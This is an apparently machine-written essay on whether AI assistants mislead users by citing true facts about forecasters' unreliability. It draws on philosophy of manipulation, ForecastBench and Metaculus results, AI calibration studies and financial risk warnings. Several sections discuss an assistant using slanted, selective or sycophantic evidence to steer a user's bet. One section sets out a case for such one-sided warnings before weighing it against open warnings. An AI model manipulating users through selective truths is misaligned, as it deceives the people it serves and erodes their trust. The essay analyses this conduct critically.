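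Yudkowsky described a version of this problem in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007), using almost the same fact that assistants cite. He told his mother that when experts say they are 99% sure, they are right only about 70% of the time. Then he realized how she might use this and hurriedly added that she should apply it to everyone, including herself. She said it was great and she would use it all the time.

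"Experts are overconfident" is an example of what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a **fully general counterargument**, one that can discredit any conclusion a person dislikes. It works equally well against a forecast that a bill will pass and a forecast that it will fail. Since it applies to every forecast, which ones it defeats in practice depends only on when somebody chooses to bring it up.

In *Beware Isolated Demands for Rigor* (2014), Alexander calls the selective use of a strict standard an **isolated demand for rigour**. He begins with a joke by the philosopher John Perry about Heraclitus, who taught that nobody can step into the same river twice. By that reasoning, an ox is no longer the animal its owner bought, so anybody may take it. Someone who used this argument only when he wanted a neighbour's ox would be making an isolated demand for rigour, because applying it consistently would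 mean giving up his own oxen too.

An assistant might tell a day trader that nobody can predict the market and then, in the same reply, recommend a diversified fund on the assumption that shares will rise over the next thirty years. The recommendation is reasonable, because the average return over decades depends on different things than next week's prices do and is supported by a long record. But to defend it, the assistant has to admit that some forecasts are better than others and then explain why the trader's is one of the bad ones.

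An assistant can fairly hold one user to a higher standard than another. Someone betting most of their savings needs better evidence than someone betting $20, and it is reasonable to ask more of a person who disagrees with well-informed people. The higher standard becomes an isolated demand for rigor when the assistant's only reason for it is that it disapproves of the user's conclusion.

### Is it manipulation?

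Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, so whether the remark qualifies depends on the account. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) that an attempt to influence someone is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage their capacity for reflection. A remark about experts engages that capacity well if the assistant then asks what the buyer's 80% is based on. The remark alone is harder to classify, because it is an argument and so appeals to reason, but it gives her almost nothing to reason about. On Sunstein's account, it is probably mildly manipulative at most.

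Robert Noggle focuses instead on the speaker's aim. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996) he argued that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that the manipulators themselves think right for that person. If an assistant judges that the evidence supports 60% confidence and argues the buyer down from 80% to 60%, it is persuading her honestly, even if its judgement is poor. If it tries to get her down to 20% because it thinks fear will keep her safe, it is manipulating her. In later work Noggle describes manipulation as tricking people into mistakes, including giving a consideration more weight than it deserves, which is a mistake that "even experts fail" can easily cause.

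Noggle's account requires an aim, and it is unclear whether an assistant has one. The model may make the remark whenever a user mentions a large sum because training rewarded replies that sounded cautious. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger, 2023) discusses this difficulty and treats intent as one of several disputed elements of manipulation. The developers' own rules have the same problem, since "trying to create" a false impression and "deliberately withholding" a fact both describe intentions.

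Michael Klenk's account avoids most of the problem. He argues that manipulators are careless, in that they choose a way of influencing someone because it works, without caring whether it helps that person see the reasons for and against. A stock phrase that training has favoured because it ends risky conversations fits this description fairly well, even if neither the assistant nor anyone at the company meant to mislead. A user deciding whether to trust the remark needs to know whether the assistant's use of it depends on the merits of the bet, which can be checked from outside the assistant.

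### Four tests

The developers' standards and the philosophers' accounts suggest four questions about any true remark that an assistant makes about forecasters.

*Would the assistant say it if the user's hunch matched the consensus?* This question comes from OpenAI's rule about similar situations and from Alexander's complaint. A medical student who avoids radiology because she expects AI to replace radiologists is betting on a forecast, and so is one who commits ten years to radiology because she expects it won't. Both have a lot at stake. An assistant that mentions experts' failures only to the student avoiding radiology treats the conventional choice as if it required no forecast.

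Suppose a user is 90% sure of an event and wants to pay 85 cents for a contract on it. If she is like Tetlock's experts, who were right about 70% of the time when they felt that sure, she will lose about 18 cents per dollar on average. At the same 70%, the woman paying 40 cents for the contract on the bill would make 75 cents per dollar. The experts' record is a much stronger argument against the 85-cent purchase, yet the 40-cent buyer is more likely to hear it because she disagrees with the market. An assistant could fairly reply that the market's agreement makes the first user's forecast more credible, but that reply relies on the forecasts of the traders who set the price.

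A true remark about forecasters misleads when it doesn't apply to the user's question or time frame, because listeners assume that it does. The assistant should be able to explain how the general finding applies to the particular bet. This is easy with the day trader, whose profits depend on the short-term price movements that even very good forecasters predict badly. Tetlock's finding about the average expert doesn't apply to the contract buyer, because that expert's accuracy fell towards chance only at three to five years. The finding about experts who felt 90% sure applies better, because she is also very sure and also predicting politics. If the assistant can't say in a sentence why a study applies to the user, it should leave the study out.

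A true remark about forecasters can mislead if the assistant leaves out the contrary part of the record. The assistant can't include everything, but OpenAI's wording sets a sensible limit, which is that an omission matters if the missing fact would materially change the user's understanding. For the contract buyer, the best forecasters' results meet that test because they change "nobody can do this" to "some people can, and I don't know whether you are one of them". For the day trader, the contrary evidence is that a small minority make money reliably and that his own eight months are some evidence too. One or two sentences are enough to cover this.

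An assistant can include the contrary part without giving it equal space. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI asked its models to give each position attention in proportion to its support. A reply that described one successful trader to the day trader for every unsuccessful one would look balanced but be badly misleading.

*Would the user object on learning why the assistant said it?* Anthropic similarly tells Claude that if it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein apply the same idea to governments. Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, they argue that officials should not adopt a policy they would be unwilling to defend in public.

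If the contract buyer asks why the assistant brought up political experts, it could say that her whole case rests on the 80% and that people who feel that sure are usually a bit too sure. She can accept that answer even if she disagrees. She would resent learning that the assistant brought them up because $10,000 seemed to it too much for her and this seemed likely to stop her. She could have discussed the $10,000 directly, and might have had a good answer.

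This question is harder to apply than the others. Some users object to any disagreement, so it should be asked about a user who accepts that the assistant may think she is wrong. The assistant may also be unable to report its reasons. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed that they could bias a model's answers, for instance by arranging earlier examples so that the correct option was always "A", and that the model's explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. An assistant's account of why it made the remark is therefore weak evidence, and a developer would learn more by varying the user's request and seeing when the remark appears.

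A remark can fail one of these tests and pass the rest. An assistant that gives every user the same lecture on Tetlock is consistent, and its motives may be harmless, but the lecture is irrelevant to most users. A relevant and complete summary can also be unfair if the assistant gives it only to users with unusual opinions.

### Three replies to the pension saver

An assistant could give at least three truthful replies to the pension saver, who is about 80% sure that AI will soon transform the economy.

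An assistant could cite only the failed predictions of AI optimists such as Simon, Minsky and Hinton, and then advise the saver not to rely on such forecasts. Every statement would be correct, but the reply would leave out the last few years, in which most forecasters underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. The saver would conclude that forecasts about AI nearly always overestimate progress.

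The assistant could also cite only the underestimates, such as the superforecasters' miss on the mathematics gold medal, and conclude that the saver may be seeing something the experts don't. This reply, which a sycophantic assistant would choose, is just as accurate and just as selective. It omits that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on output and employment by now, though the saver's decision depends far more on the economy than on mathematics.

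The damage from citing only part of the record depends on how close the saver is to changing their mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a saver who is 80% confident would drop to 75% after hearing the full record, drop to 60% after hearing only the failures, and rise to 92% after hearing only the underestimates. In the earlier example, stopping contributions made sense only above 90%, so that saver should keep paying in, but would stop after hearing only the underestimates. Another saver has a generous state pension and breaks even at 70%. This person should stop based on the full record, but hearing only the failures would wrongly persuade them to continue.

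So the same slanted warning, though its facts are true, can do no visible harm to one user and reverse another's sound decision. The assistant can't tell which will happen unless it knows the user's break-even point, and if it knows that, it has little need for the slanted warning.

In a better reply, the assistant might briefly say that early predictions about AI were far too optimistic, that recent ones have mostly been too cautious about what it can do, and that large economic effects have so far been slow to arrive. None of this settles what the economy will look like in thirty years. The assistant can then ask what the saver would live on if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

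The conversation then turns to money. If an employer matches the saver's contributions, stopping gives up part of their pay now, whatever AI does later. If the saver mainly worries that the money will be out of reach, they could contribute just enough to get the full match and put the rest in an account they can draw on at any time. The forecast may not even be a reason to save less. If machines replace much human work, wages could fall while company owners grow rich, and a pension fund invested in shares would be one of the few ways for an ordinary worker to own part of those companies. An assistant that discussed only the record of forecasters, however fairly, would never reach these points.

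### The case for a one-sided warning

There is a serious argument for slanting the evidence anyway to protect the user. Confident users are, on average, too confident. Their losses can be severe, as when someone stakes their savings or gives up a job they can't get back, while a missed opportunity usually leaves a person where they were. Balanced evidence may also fail to correct their overconfidence. Taber and Lodge (2006) gave people arguments on both sides of gun control and affirmative action. Those with strong opinions accepted the arguments they liked, looked for flaws in the others, and often ended up with more extreme views. If the assistant tells the contract buyer that some forecasters are excellent, she may decide she is one of them.

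This argument can be strong, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 100 confident users consult an assistant. Eighty have bad bets that would lose $5,000 each on average, and twenty have good bets that would gain $3,000 each. If the assistant misleads them with a one-sided warning that stops half of each group, it prevents $200,000 in losses and $30,000 in gains, leaving the users as a group $170,000 better off.

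But the assistant could tell the user every premise of this argument. It can say that people who feel this sure are usually less accurate than they think, that losing $10,000 would hurt her more than winning would help, and that it is leaning towards caution for those reasons. This is still a forceful warning, but one she can check against her own case. She can see that the reasons apply to her less than to most people if she has a long record of good forecasts or $500,000 in the bank, and that they apply fully if she has neither.

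In the same example, suppose the open warning stops only 45% of the people with bad bets and 10% of those with good ones. It prevents $180,000 of losses and costs $6,000 in missed gains, so the group is $174,000 better off, slightly more than under the one-sided warning. Real users may not respond this way, and if the open warning stopped far fewer of the bad bets, the one-sided warning would be better financially. There is some reason for optimism, since Guess and Coppock found in three large survey experiments that people who read evidence against their political views generally moved a little towards it.

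A calculation for one conversation also leaves out the effects on later ones, and the same assistant advises many people repeatedly. Anthropic argues in its constitution that a dishonest act that looks justified in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. A saver who discovers that the assistant mentioned only the failed predictions about AI has good reason to discount its next warning, which might be about a fraud.

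Some openly one-sided warnings are honest. Since 2018, European regulators have required firms that sell contracts for difference, a risky way to bet on price movements with borrowed money, to display the percentage of their retail accounts that lose money. The notice leaves out the customers who win, but readers can see that it is a warning, and the figure describes customers of the firm they are about to use. An assistant can do the same by saying that it is giving a warning and quoting a rate that fits the user.

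A long account of the forecasting record, balanced or slanted, is of little use to a user who is in no state to weigh it, such as a gambler trying to win back the rent. This is true even though the argument for slanting the evidence is most persuasive in such cases. The assistant can talk about the rent without mentioning the experts.

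## Can an assistant doubt the experts and trust its own forecast?

If an assistant tells the contract buyer that nobody can forecast legislation, that claim applies to the assistant too. If it then advises her against the bet, it is usually relying on its own forecast. Whether that forecast deserves more trust than hers depends partly on the evidence, which changed a good deal during 2026.

### Three double standards

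An assistant most obviously contradicts itself when it calls prediction hopeless and then predicts that the user will fail. If it says that nobody can know whether the bill will pass, but also that she will lose her $10,000, it has predicted that the bill will fail. She can test this prediction by asking about the opposite contract, which costs 60 cents and would be worth 80 cents if the bill had only a 20% chance of passing. If the assistant would discourage that purchase too, it doesn't expect the bill to fail. It probably thinks that 40 cents is about the right price for her contract, which is a different claim and easier to defend.

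The same two statements can be consistent in the day trader's case. A casino can't predict the next spin of a roulette wheel, but it can predict that its customers will lose money over a year. Similarly, an assistant can forecast that most day traders will lose money after costs without forecasting the price of any share. But it then has to admit that some things about trading are predictable.

An assistant that says "I can't predict what will happen, but I wouldn't do this" still implies a probability. By the logarithmic measure used earlier, a buyer with $100,000 should stake $10,000 at 40 cents if the chance of winning is above 43%. Advising her not to buy therefore implies a chance below 43%, unless the assistant has some other reason, such as that she will soon need the money. Advising the pension saver to keep paying in implies only that the chance of a transformed economy is below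 the 90% at which stopping broke even in that example. Many people could accept that without a precise forecast. The advice on the bill needs much better support, because its 43% threshold is so close to the market price of 40 cents.

The third double standard is to use the unreliability of forecasts to avoid giving a number. The buyer has said 80%, and anyone can later check her record. If she asks for the assistant's estimate and it replies that nobody can put a number on politics, she has nothing to compare with her own. Models can produce a number when asked. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt that requires a probability and offers the base rate as a fallback. An assistant with no special knowledge of a bill could start from how often bills at the same stage pass. Declining is reasonable when a question is too vague to score.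 For example, "AI will transform the economy" can't be scored until the saver says what would count as transforming it.

### How well the best systems forecast

The main comparison between AI systems and superforecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The other half are "market" questions, taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and these more often concern one-off events. Teams submit probabilities, and the institute scores them as the outcomes become known.

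In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the leading system, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap like the observed one about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

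The humans in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024. Because they and the AI systems answered different questions, the institute adjusts every score for the difficulty of the question, and it acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that steadily improving AI systems are being compared with two-year-old human forecasts. It adds that the superforecasters hardly updated their answers and worked mostly alone, although research shows that they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound and limits what "parity" means. It matters less for the contract buyer, who is also forecasting alone and has probably never had a forecast scored.

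The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids both problems by having professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Metaculus says that in its spring 2026 tournament, ten professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, which the bots could not see. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question in the following season. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935).

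On a yes-or-no question, the bot team scores 100 × ln(*b*/*h*) points, where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. If the professionals gave 60% to an event that occurred, a bot team 0.26 points behind gave it 59.8%. In the second quarter of 2025 the bot team had trailed by 20 points, which corresponds to giving the same event 49%.

The best individual professionals still have an advantage. Four of the ten outranked every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The bots also vary greatly in quality. When Wilson combined all 274 into one team, that team trailed the professionals by 12 points.

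Some human forecasters have changed their minds as a result. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). His main reason is that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour, so it can base nearly every step of a forecast on historical rates where a person would have to rely on judgment.

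An assistant therefore can't truthfully say in December 2026 that neither people nor machines can forecast political events a few months ahead. It may still forecast poorly itself, because the systems in these tournaments differ from the assistant a user talks to.

### The assistant in the chat window

A specialized forecasting system is usually a general model with a program around it. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the program leads the model through a long research process, which makes the system slower and more expensive than an ordinary chat. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives a final probability.

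Metaculus also enters simpler bots, which are more like a chat assistant. Each one typically searches the internet, follows a prompt of about thirty lines, makes five forecasts and combines them. In the second quarter of 2025, the best of these finished second out of 96. By spring 2026 the best was 18th out of 173, because the specialized systems had pulled ahead. In all eight pairs that Metaculus compared, a model set to reason for longer beat the same model on its standard setting. A quick reply in a chat may therefore be worse than the best forecast the same model can make. In November 2026, Alexander estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialized systems and expected them to match the top humans by the end of the year.

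That estimate offers little reassurance if the assistant answers from memory. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the text of 3,000 past Polymarket questions. On recent events, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Always giving the overall base rate would have scored about 0.216. The newer Claude models did no better than the older ones. All four have since been superseded, but a better model would still have no information about a committee vote that took place after its training.

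Searching the web improves a model's forecasts, though perhaps less than one would expect. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup, with and without web access. Forecasts of each match's three possible results were scored from 0 to 2, where lower is better and giving each result a one-in-three chance scores 0.67. A day before kickoff, web access improved the average score from 0.535 to 0.512. The models searched when making only 84.5% of the forecasts for which they had web access, and one model did so for fewer than half. Before giving the contract buyer a probability, the assistant should look up the bill's current status, and it should tell her if it hasn't.

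### Where the forecasts are weakest

Tournament questions are mostly about whether something will happen, but a person deciding whether to act needs to know what will happen if they do. The day trader, for example, wants to know whether he would earn a living if he resigned. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions roughly a year ago, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and the institute is preparing a better test.

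The trader may not learn what effect resigning would have, even from a correct answer to a conditional question. People who resign to trade may have larger savings or better trading records than those who stay in their jobs, and their results may partly reflect those differences. An assistant that forecasts his income from the results of people who resigned should say that they may differ from him.

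AI progress is another weak area, as the recent run of underestimates showed. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asked models to predict future scores on AI benchmarks. All of them predicted further gains, but the predicted amounts varied widely. The pension saver could get quite different forecasts from two assistants, so neither should present its own as settled.

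Better models forecast worse on at least one kind of question. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public health measure brought them down. They showed models the first 60 steps, while cases were still growing, and asked for forecasts up to 210 steps ahead. Each forecast gave a range of values, including one that the outcome should exceed only 10% of the time. Models that scored higher on general tests tended to forecast less accurately (a rank correlation of −0.62, where −1 would mean that accuracy always fell as capability rose).

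The better models recognized exponential growth more clearly and raised the top of their range to follow it, but left the bottom about where it was. Under a standard scoring rule, when the outcome falls below the high value, the penalty is a tenth of the distance between them. If cases fall back to 100, the penalty is 90 points for a high value of 1,000 and 990 points for one of 10,000. If cases had reached 10,000, the higher value would have scored far better. The models were therefore good at detecting the trend but overestimated how likely it was to continue. When Merrill and colleagues replaced the exponential growth with steady, linear growth and kept the sudden falls, more capable models did better again, with a correlation of +0.61.

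The same pattern appeared in real data on COVID-19, American house prices, hyperinflation and measles. Knowing about the danger did not always help. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, it noted that a currency reform might stabilize them but still followed the trend. Its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

Merrill and colleagues chose most of the real cases because the trend had broken, so their study can't show how often this happens in practice. The measles data are better evidence because they cover 35 seasons, whatever the outcome. More capable models also did better on yes-or-no questions about the same simulated worlds, so the problem hardly affects the bet on the bill, but it does affect users betting on how far something will grow, such as a cryptocurrency or house prices.

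The pension saver's belief also depends on fast growth continuing. Forecasters have recently underestimated AI's progress, but in these experiments models overestimated how far rapid growth would go. An assistant therefore can't safely correct its forecasts by always adjusting them in the same direction.

### Matching good forecasters and beating a price

The contract buyer needs a forecast that is better than the price, and matching superforecasters doesn't guarantee that. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared each of 527 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. After allowing for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. This comparison was demanding because the price in the official question set was ten days older. But three-quarters of the entries on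 the public leaderboard also scored no better than they would have by copying that older price.

ForecastBench reports results on an index equal to 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is an adjusted Brier score, so higher numbers are better. Dominus's figures for market questions in August 2026 were as follows.

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
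| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Nearly all of the ordinary models' apparent skill came from the price, and they would have done better to repeat it unchanged. Cassi's system and the superforecasters probably do add information beyond the price. Each beat the due-date price when tested individually (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017), and Dominus argues that these individual tests are fair because other people had singled out both before the analysis. However, neither result is statistically significant after correction for 527 tests.

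The results for the World Cup were similar. Two hours before kickoff, the best of the seven models scored 0.497, and the bookmakers' odds scored 0.498 after Schröder and colleagues removed the bookmakers' profit margin. Bettors have to pay that margin, so betting on a forecast that only matches the odds loses money. Betting odds also appeared far more often in the explanations from models with web access than in those from models without it, so part of the accuracy of the models with web access may have come from the bookmakers.

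Asking a second assistant would add little. The seven models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943, and averaging them barely improved the score. If the contract buyer asks ChatGPT and then Claude about the bill and gets 55% from both, she has learned only slightly more than she would have from one.

Some specialized systems seem to beat markets. A founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. At fair prices, the chance of doing that by luck is at most 35 in 2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000, so luck is unlikely to explain it unless a great many people tried. But that system was built for trading, and its success doesn't give an edge to an assistant answering a question in a chat.

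The market-price argument therefore applies to the assistant as well as to the user. If the assistant tells her that the bill's true chance is 25%, it is claiming to be more accurate than the market's 40-cent price, and most AI forecasters have no record to support that claim.

### Too sure and not sure enough

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from Kalshi and found all of them overconfident. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average gap of 12 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. It was the only model to do better than forecasting the base rate for every question, and only narrowly. A version of GPT-5.2 set to reason at great length had the worst calibration, although it was about as accurate as the others.

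Later work does not show a uniform bias. Schröder and colleagues found that the models' football probabilities matched the results fairly well, with no consistent error in either direction. The models' favoured result also occurred more often when they stated more confidence, rising from about 50% of the time when they were least confident to 73% when they were most confident. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) found that training on scored outcomes made a model more accurate and better calibrated.

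AI forecasts can also be too cautious. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test of forecasts about American interest rates. Before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100% and the market put it in the low 90s, while the AI system's forecast fell below 90% before rising. The Fed cut rates. One success doesn't justify saying 100%, and Good Judgment had a reason to pick this example, but the AI gave too little weight to evidence that others read correctly. Its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices.

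A model's confidence can change as it gathers information without a matching change in accuracy. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) recorded two models' probabilities during this process. On one set of questions, their Brier scores improved by about 0.03 while their confidence rose by only 1.6 points. On another, one model's confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9% while its score got slightly worse. A user therefore can't assume that an assistant's forecast is improving just because the assistant grows more certain as it reads.

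An assistant that moves every forecast towards 50% to sound modest misleads its users, and its caution can cost them as much as overconfidence would. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance that the bill will pass, but the assistant says 50%. A buyer with $20,000 needs a chance above 55% for the $10,000 order to make sense, so the assistant's answer would talk her out of a good bet.

### What consistency requires

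An assistant that questions the buyer's forecast should give its own probability when she asks for one or when its advice depends on one. It should say what the number is based on and what track record, if any, such numbers have. It should also discount its own forecast by the same rule it applies to hers.

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) offers a useful way to think about that discount by defining a model's relative competence as the predictive value it has once an outside forecast, such as a market price, is available. In the paper's main test, the model gives its own forecast without first seeing the outside one. An assistant could likewise estimate the bill's chances before looking at the price, and ideally before hearing the buyer's 80%, since assistants have a known tendency to agree with users.

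Suppose the assistant forecasts 55% and the market 40%. The weight the assistant should give its own forecast depends on how similar disagreements turned out. If such events occurred 43% of the time, 3 points above the market's forecast in a gap of 15, the right weight is 0.2. The assistant's adjusted forecast is then 43%, barely above the 42% that the buyer needs to break even with a 2-cent fee.

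With the same weight, her 80% becomes 48%. An assistant that lowered her estimate all the way to the price but left its own at 55% would be applying the double standard. The weights need not be equal, though. Her estimate should get more weight if she works for the committee handling the bill or has a long record of scored forecasts. The assistant's might get more if it has read two hundred news stories and she has read two.

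Few assistants will know how accurate they have been when they disagreed with markets. They can still say that most AI systems have forecast less accurately than market prices, and that the published results often come from other models with different tools. An assistant that cites Tetlock's findings on experts to the user but omits this evidence about AI forecasts is being selective.

The day trader needs an estimate of his own chances. If the assistant gives him the 27% calculated from the Brazilian figures, it should also state the group and the assumptions behind the number, so that he can dispute them, which he couldn't do if it told him only that he will probably fail.

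### Does a number invite too much trust?

Li and colleagues warn that users tend to put too much trust in probabilities that look precise, especially in finance. They did not test this, but it seems plausible. A buyer who hears "55%" from an assistant and sees a price of 40 cents may take the difference for an edge and bet more. A user with no view of her own could treat the number as a tip.

The assistant still influences her if it withholds the number, though. Telling her that "experts barely beat chance" moves her estimate by an amount that neither of them can see. If the assistant says "unlikely" instead, one person may take that to mean 10% and another 40%, and at this price that difference determines whether the bet is worth taking. If it states a probability, she can at least ask where it came from and check later how accurate such numbers were.

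The objection is a better argument about how to give the number than about whether to give it. The assistant can ask for the buyer's reasons first, so that she doesn't just adopt its estimate. If it says 55%, it should immediately add that AI systems usually lose to the market when they disagree with it, and that its adjusted figure is about 43%. It can also give a range. If it thinks anything from 35% to 50% is reasonable, the range includes her break-even point, so she learns that the assistant's forecast can't settle whether to buy. How much she can afford to lose then matters more than further argument about the bill.

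Sometimes the user doesn't need a point estimate. An assistant that put the chance of the economy being transformed at 37% would claim more precision than any track record supports. It can instead tell the pension saver that it makes sense to stop saving only if the chance is above 90%, that its own rough estimate is well below that, and which developments would raise it.

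## Do warnings about unreliable forecasts improve decisions?

A warning about forecasts might lead a user to bet less, hold a more accurate belief, or end up better off, but these outcomes don't always occur together. Suppose a warning lowers the contract buyer's estimate from 80% to 35% when the bill's true chance is 50%. Her belief becomes more accurate, but she skips a bet that would have earned her $2,500 on average before fees. If the true chance is 30% and the warning lowers her estimate only to 50%, her belief also becomes more accurate, but she may still place the order and lose $2,500 on average.

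Most of the relevant studies measured how much risk people took or how closely they followed advice. Fewer measured accuracy, and hardly any measured whether people were better off. Nobody seems to have tested how users with a real bet in mind respond when an assistant mentions the unreliability of expert forecasts, so the evidence comes from investment warnings, forecasting lessons and experiments with chatbots.

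### Compulsory loss warnings

A European rule requires sellers of contracts for difference to display their clients' loss rate, which is the closest official counterpart to telling a user that most people lose. According to Better Regulation's *Annex II Risk warnings*, each firm must recalculate its percentage every three months and print the warning at least as large as the main text.

The effect of this warning is hard to isolate because the European markets regulator, ESMA (2018), introduced it in a package with other rules. These rules limited how much clients could borrow to trade, made firms close losing positions at a set point, capped clients' total losses and restricted the incentives firms could offer. The package was temporary, and national regulators such as the Central Bank of Ireland replaced it with their own measures.

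The published percentages can't show whether the warning works, either. Suppose 1,000 people would open accounts without a warning and 800 of them would lose money. If the warning deters half of the winners and half of the losers, 400 of the remaining 500 lose money. The figure is still 80%, although 400 people have avoided a loss. *Analysing CFD Retail Investors' Performance in a Post MiFID II Environment* (Peshev, 2021) found that more than 80% of a sample of clients lost money, but this doesn't show that the warning failed. Some firms also display the warning badly. *Trading is a losing game* (2024), an audit of the 14 most popular British apps for these contracts, found that 31.6% of the warnings broke the regulator's standards.

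*The salience of Informed Risk* (Santorsola, Caferra and Morone, 2021) tested a warning on its own, though the warning gave no loss rate. In the experiment, 177 business students in Italy could keep 10 units of an experimental currency or give them up to enter lotteries that paid between 2.5 and 96.25 units. The warning told students that they were in a risky context and should choose their level of risk responsibly. Of the students who saw no warning, 19.5% quit the lotteries, compared with 12.5% of those who saw it once (not a statistically significant difference) and 38.5% of those who saw it after every choice. But the last group could also change each choice after reading the warning, so the pause may have affected their decisions as much as the wording did.

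The students who quit probably made a mistake. The lotteries followed a standard design, with the highest and lowest prizes set at 25 times the standard ones. If the researchers scaled the other prizes by the same factor, a student who always picked the safer lottery would have won at least 40 units, four times the amount for staying out. The repeated warning reduced risk-taking, which is what the study measured, but it may have left some students poorer.

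A warning can also put people off useful investments. TISA, a British industry body for savings and investment firms, tested a version that mentioned long-run returns as well as risk. According to TISA's *Risk Warnings Summary Report* (2024), this raised the amount that women said they would invest by 21%, and men by 7%. The TISA technical report explains that these answers came from an online survey and that no real money was invested. TISA's members gain when people invest more, and the experiment did not show that investing more would leave people better off. Still, an assistant that tells the pension saver only that markets can fall might discourage them from saving what they need.

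People may also stop noticing a stock phrase. In *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments*, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reports that investors often treat the usual warning, "your capital is at risk", as white noise. Users may likewise tune out an assistant's frequent reminders that forecasting is hard. Randomized trials on a working trading website could provide stronger evidence about real investors. In *Risk Disclosures and Investor Behavior*, Gathergood, Quispe-Torreblanca and Stewart (2024) registered a trial that compares a standard warning with more detailed ones. Gathergood and colleagues registered another in 2025 to test why such warnings have an effect.

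### Messages about gambling odds

The wording of a gambling message can change what people believe about their chances. Newall, Walasek and Ludvig (2020), in *Equivalent gambling warning labels are perceived differently*, described the same game in two ways. One label gave the average percentage of stakes that the game pays back, and the other gave the percentage it keeps. People understood the second label better and thought they were less likely to win. The study measured only beliefs, so people might have bet just as much.

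Slogans without information seem to do little. Newall and colleagues reported in 2022 that the British message "When the fun stops, stop" did not noticeably reduce betting on an online roulette game. Gainsbury and colleagues, cited by Santorsola and colleagues, had more encouraging results with messages that informed gamblers or asked them to assess their own play. These messages prompted gamblers to think about the time and money they had spent. By analogy, asking the day trader for his total result after costs may work better than telling him that trading is risky.

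### Lessons in base rates and probability

Training can make people's forecasts more accurate. In the Good Judgment Project, Chang and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or no training in four yearly tournaments. The training took less than an hour and taught people to use base rates, average independent evidence, update their forecasts and watch for common biases. Each year, trained forecasters' Brier scores were between 6% and 12% better than untrained forecasters'.

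Such a gain could keep the contract buyer from betting far too much. Suppose events she calls 80% likely happen 64% of the time. Correcting this error completely would improve her average score by 10%, from 0.256 to 0.230. At 40 cents she should still buy, but her Kelly stake would fall from 67% to 40% of her funds.

The evidence that base rates produced the gain is weaker. In the first year, some volunteers were taught instead to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. That lesson improved their scores by 11%, compared with 10% for the lesson that included base rates. The link between comparison classes and accuracy doesn't prove that base rates helped, because forecasters chose when to use comparison classes and may have used them on questions they understood better.

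Chang and colleagues also review earlier attempts to correct biases and conclude that telling people about a bias is the easiest method and the least effective. An assistant that says "even experts are overconfident" is using this method. Teaching people a procedure, such as looking for reasons why they might be wrong, has worked better. An assistant could take a user through one in a few minutes, but the volunteers in these tournaments also practised on more than 30 questions a year and could see their scores.

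Not everyone needs to become less confident. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* reports that forecasters' confidence in a three-year tournament roughly matched their accuracy. If well-calibrated people respond to a general warning by becoming less confident in every forecast, their forecasts get worse.

### Forecasting with an AI assistant

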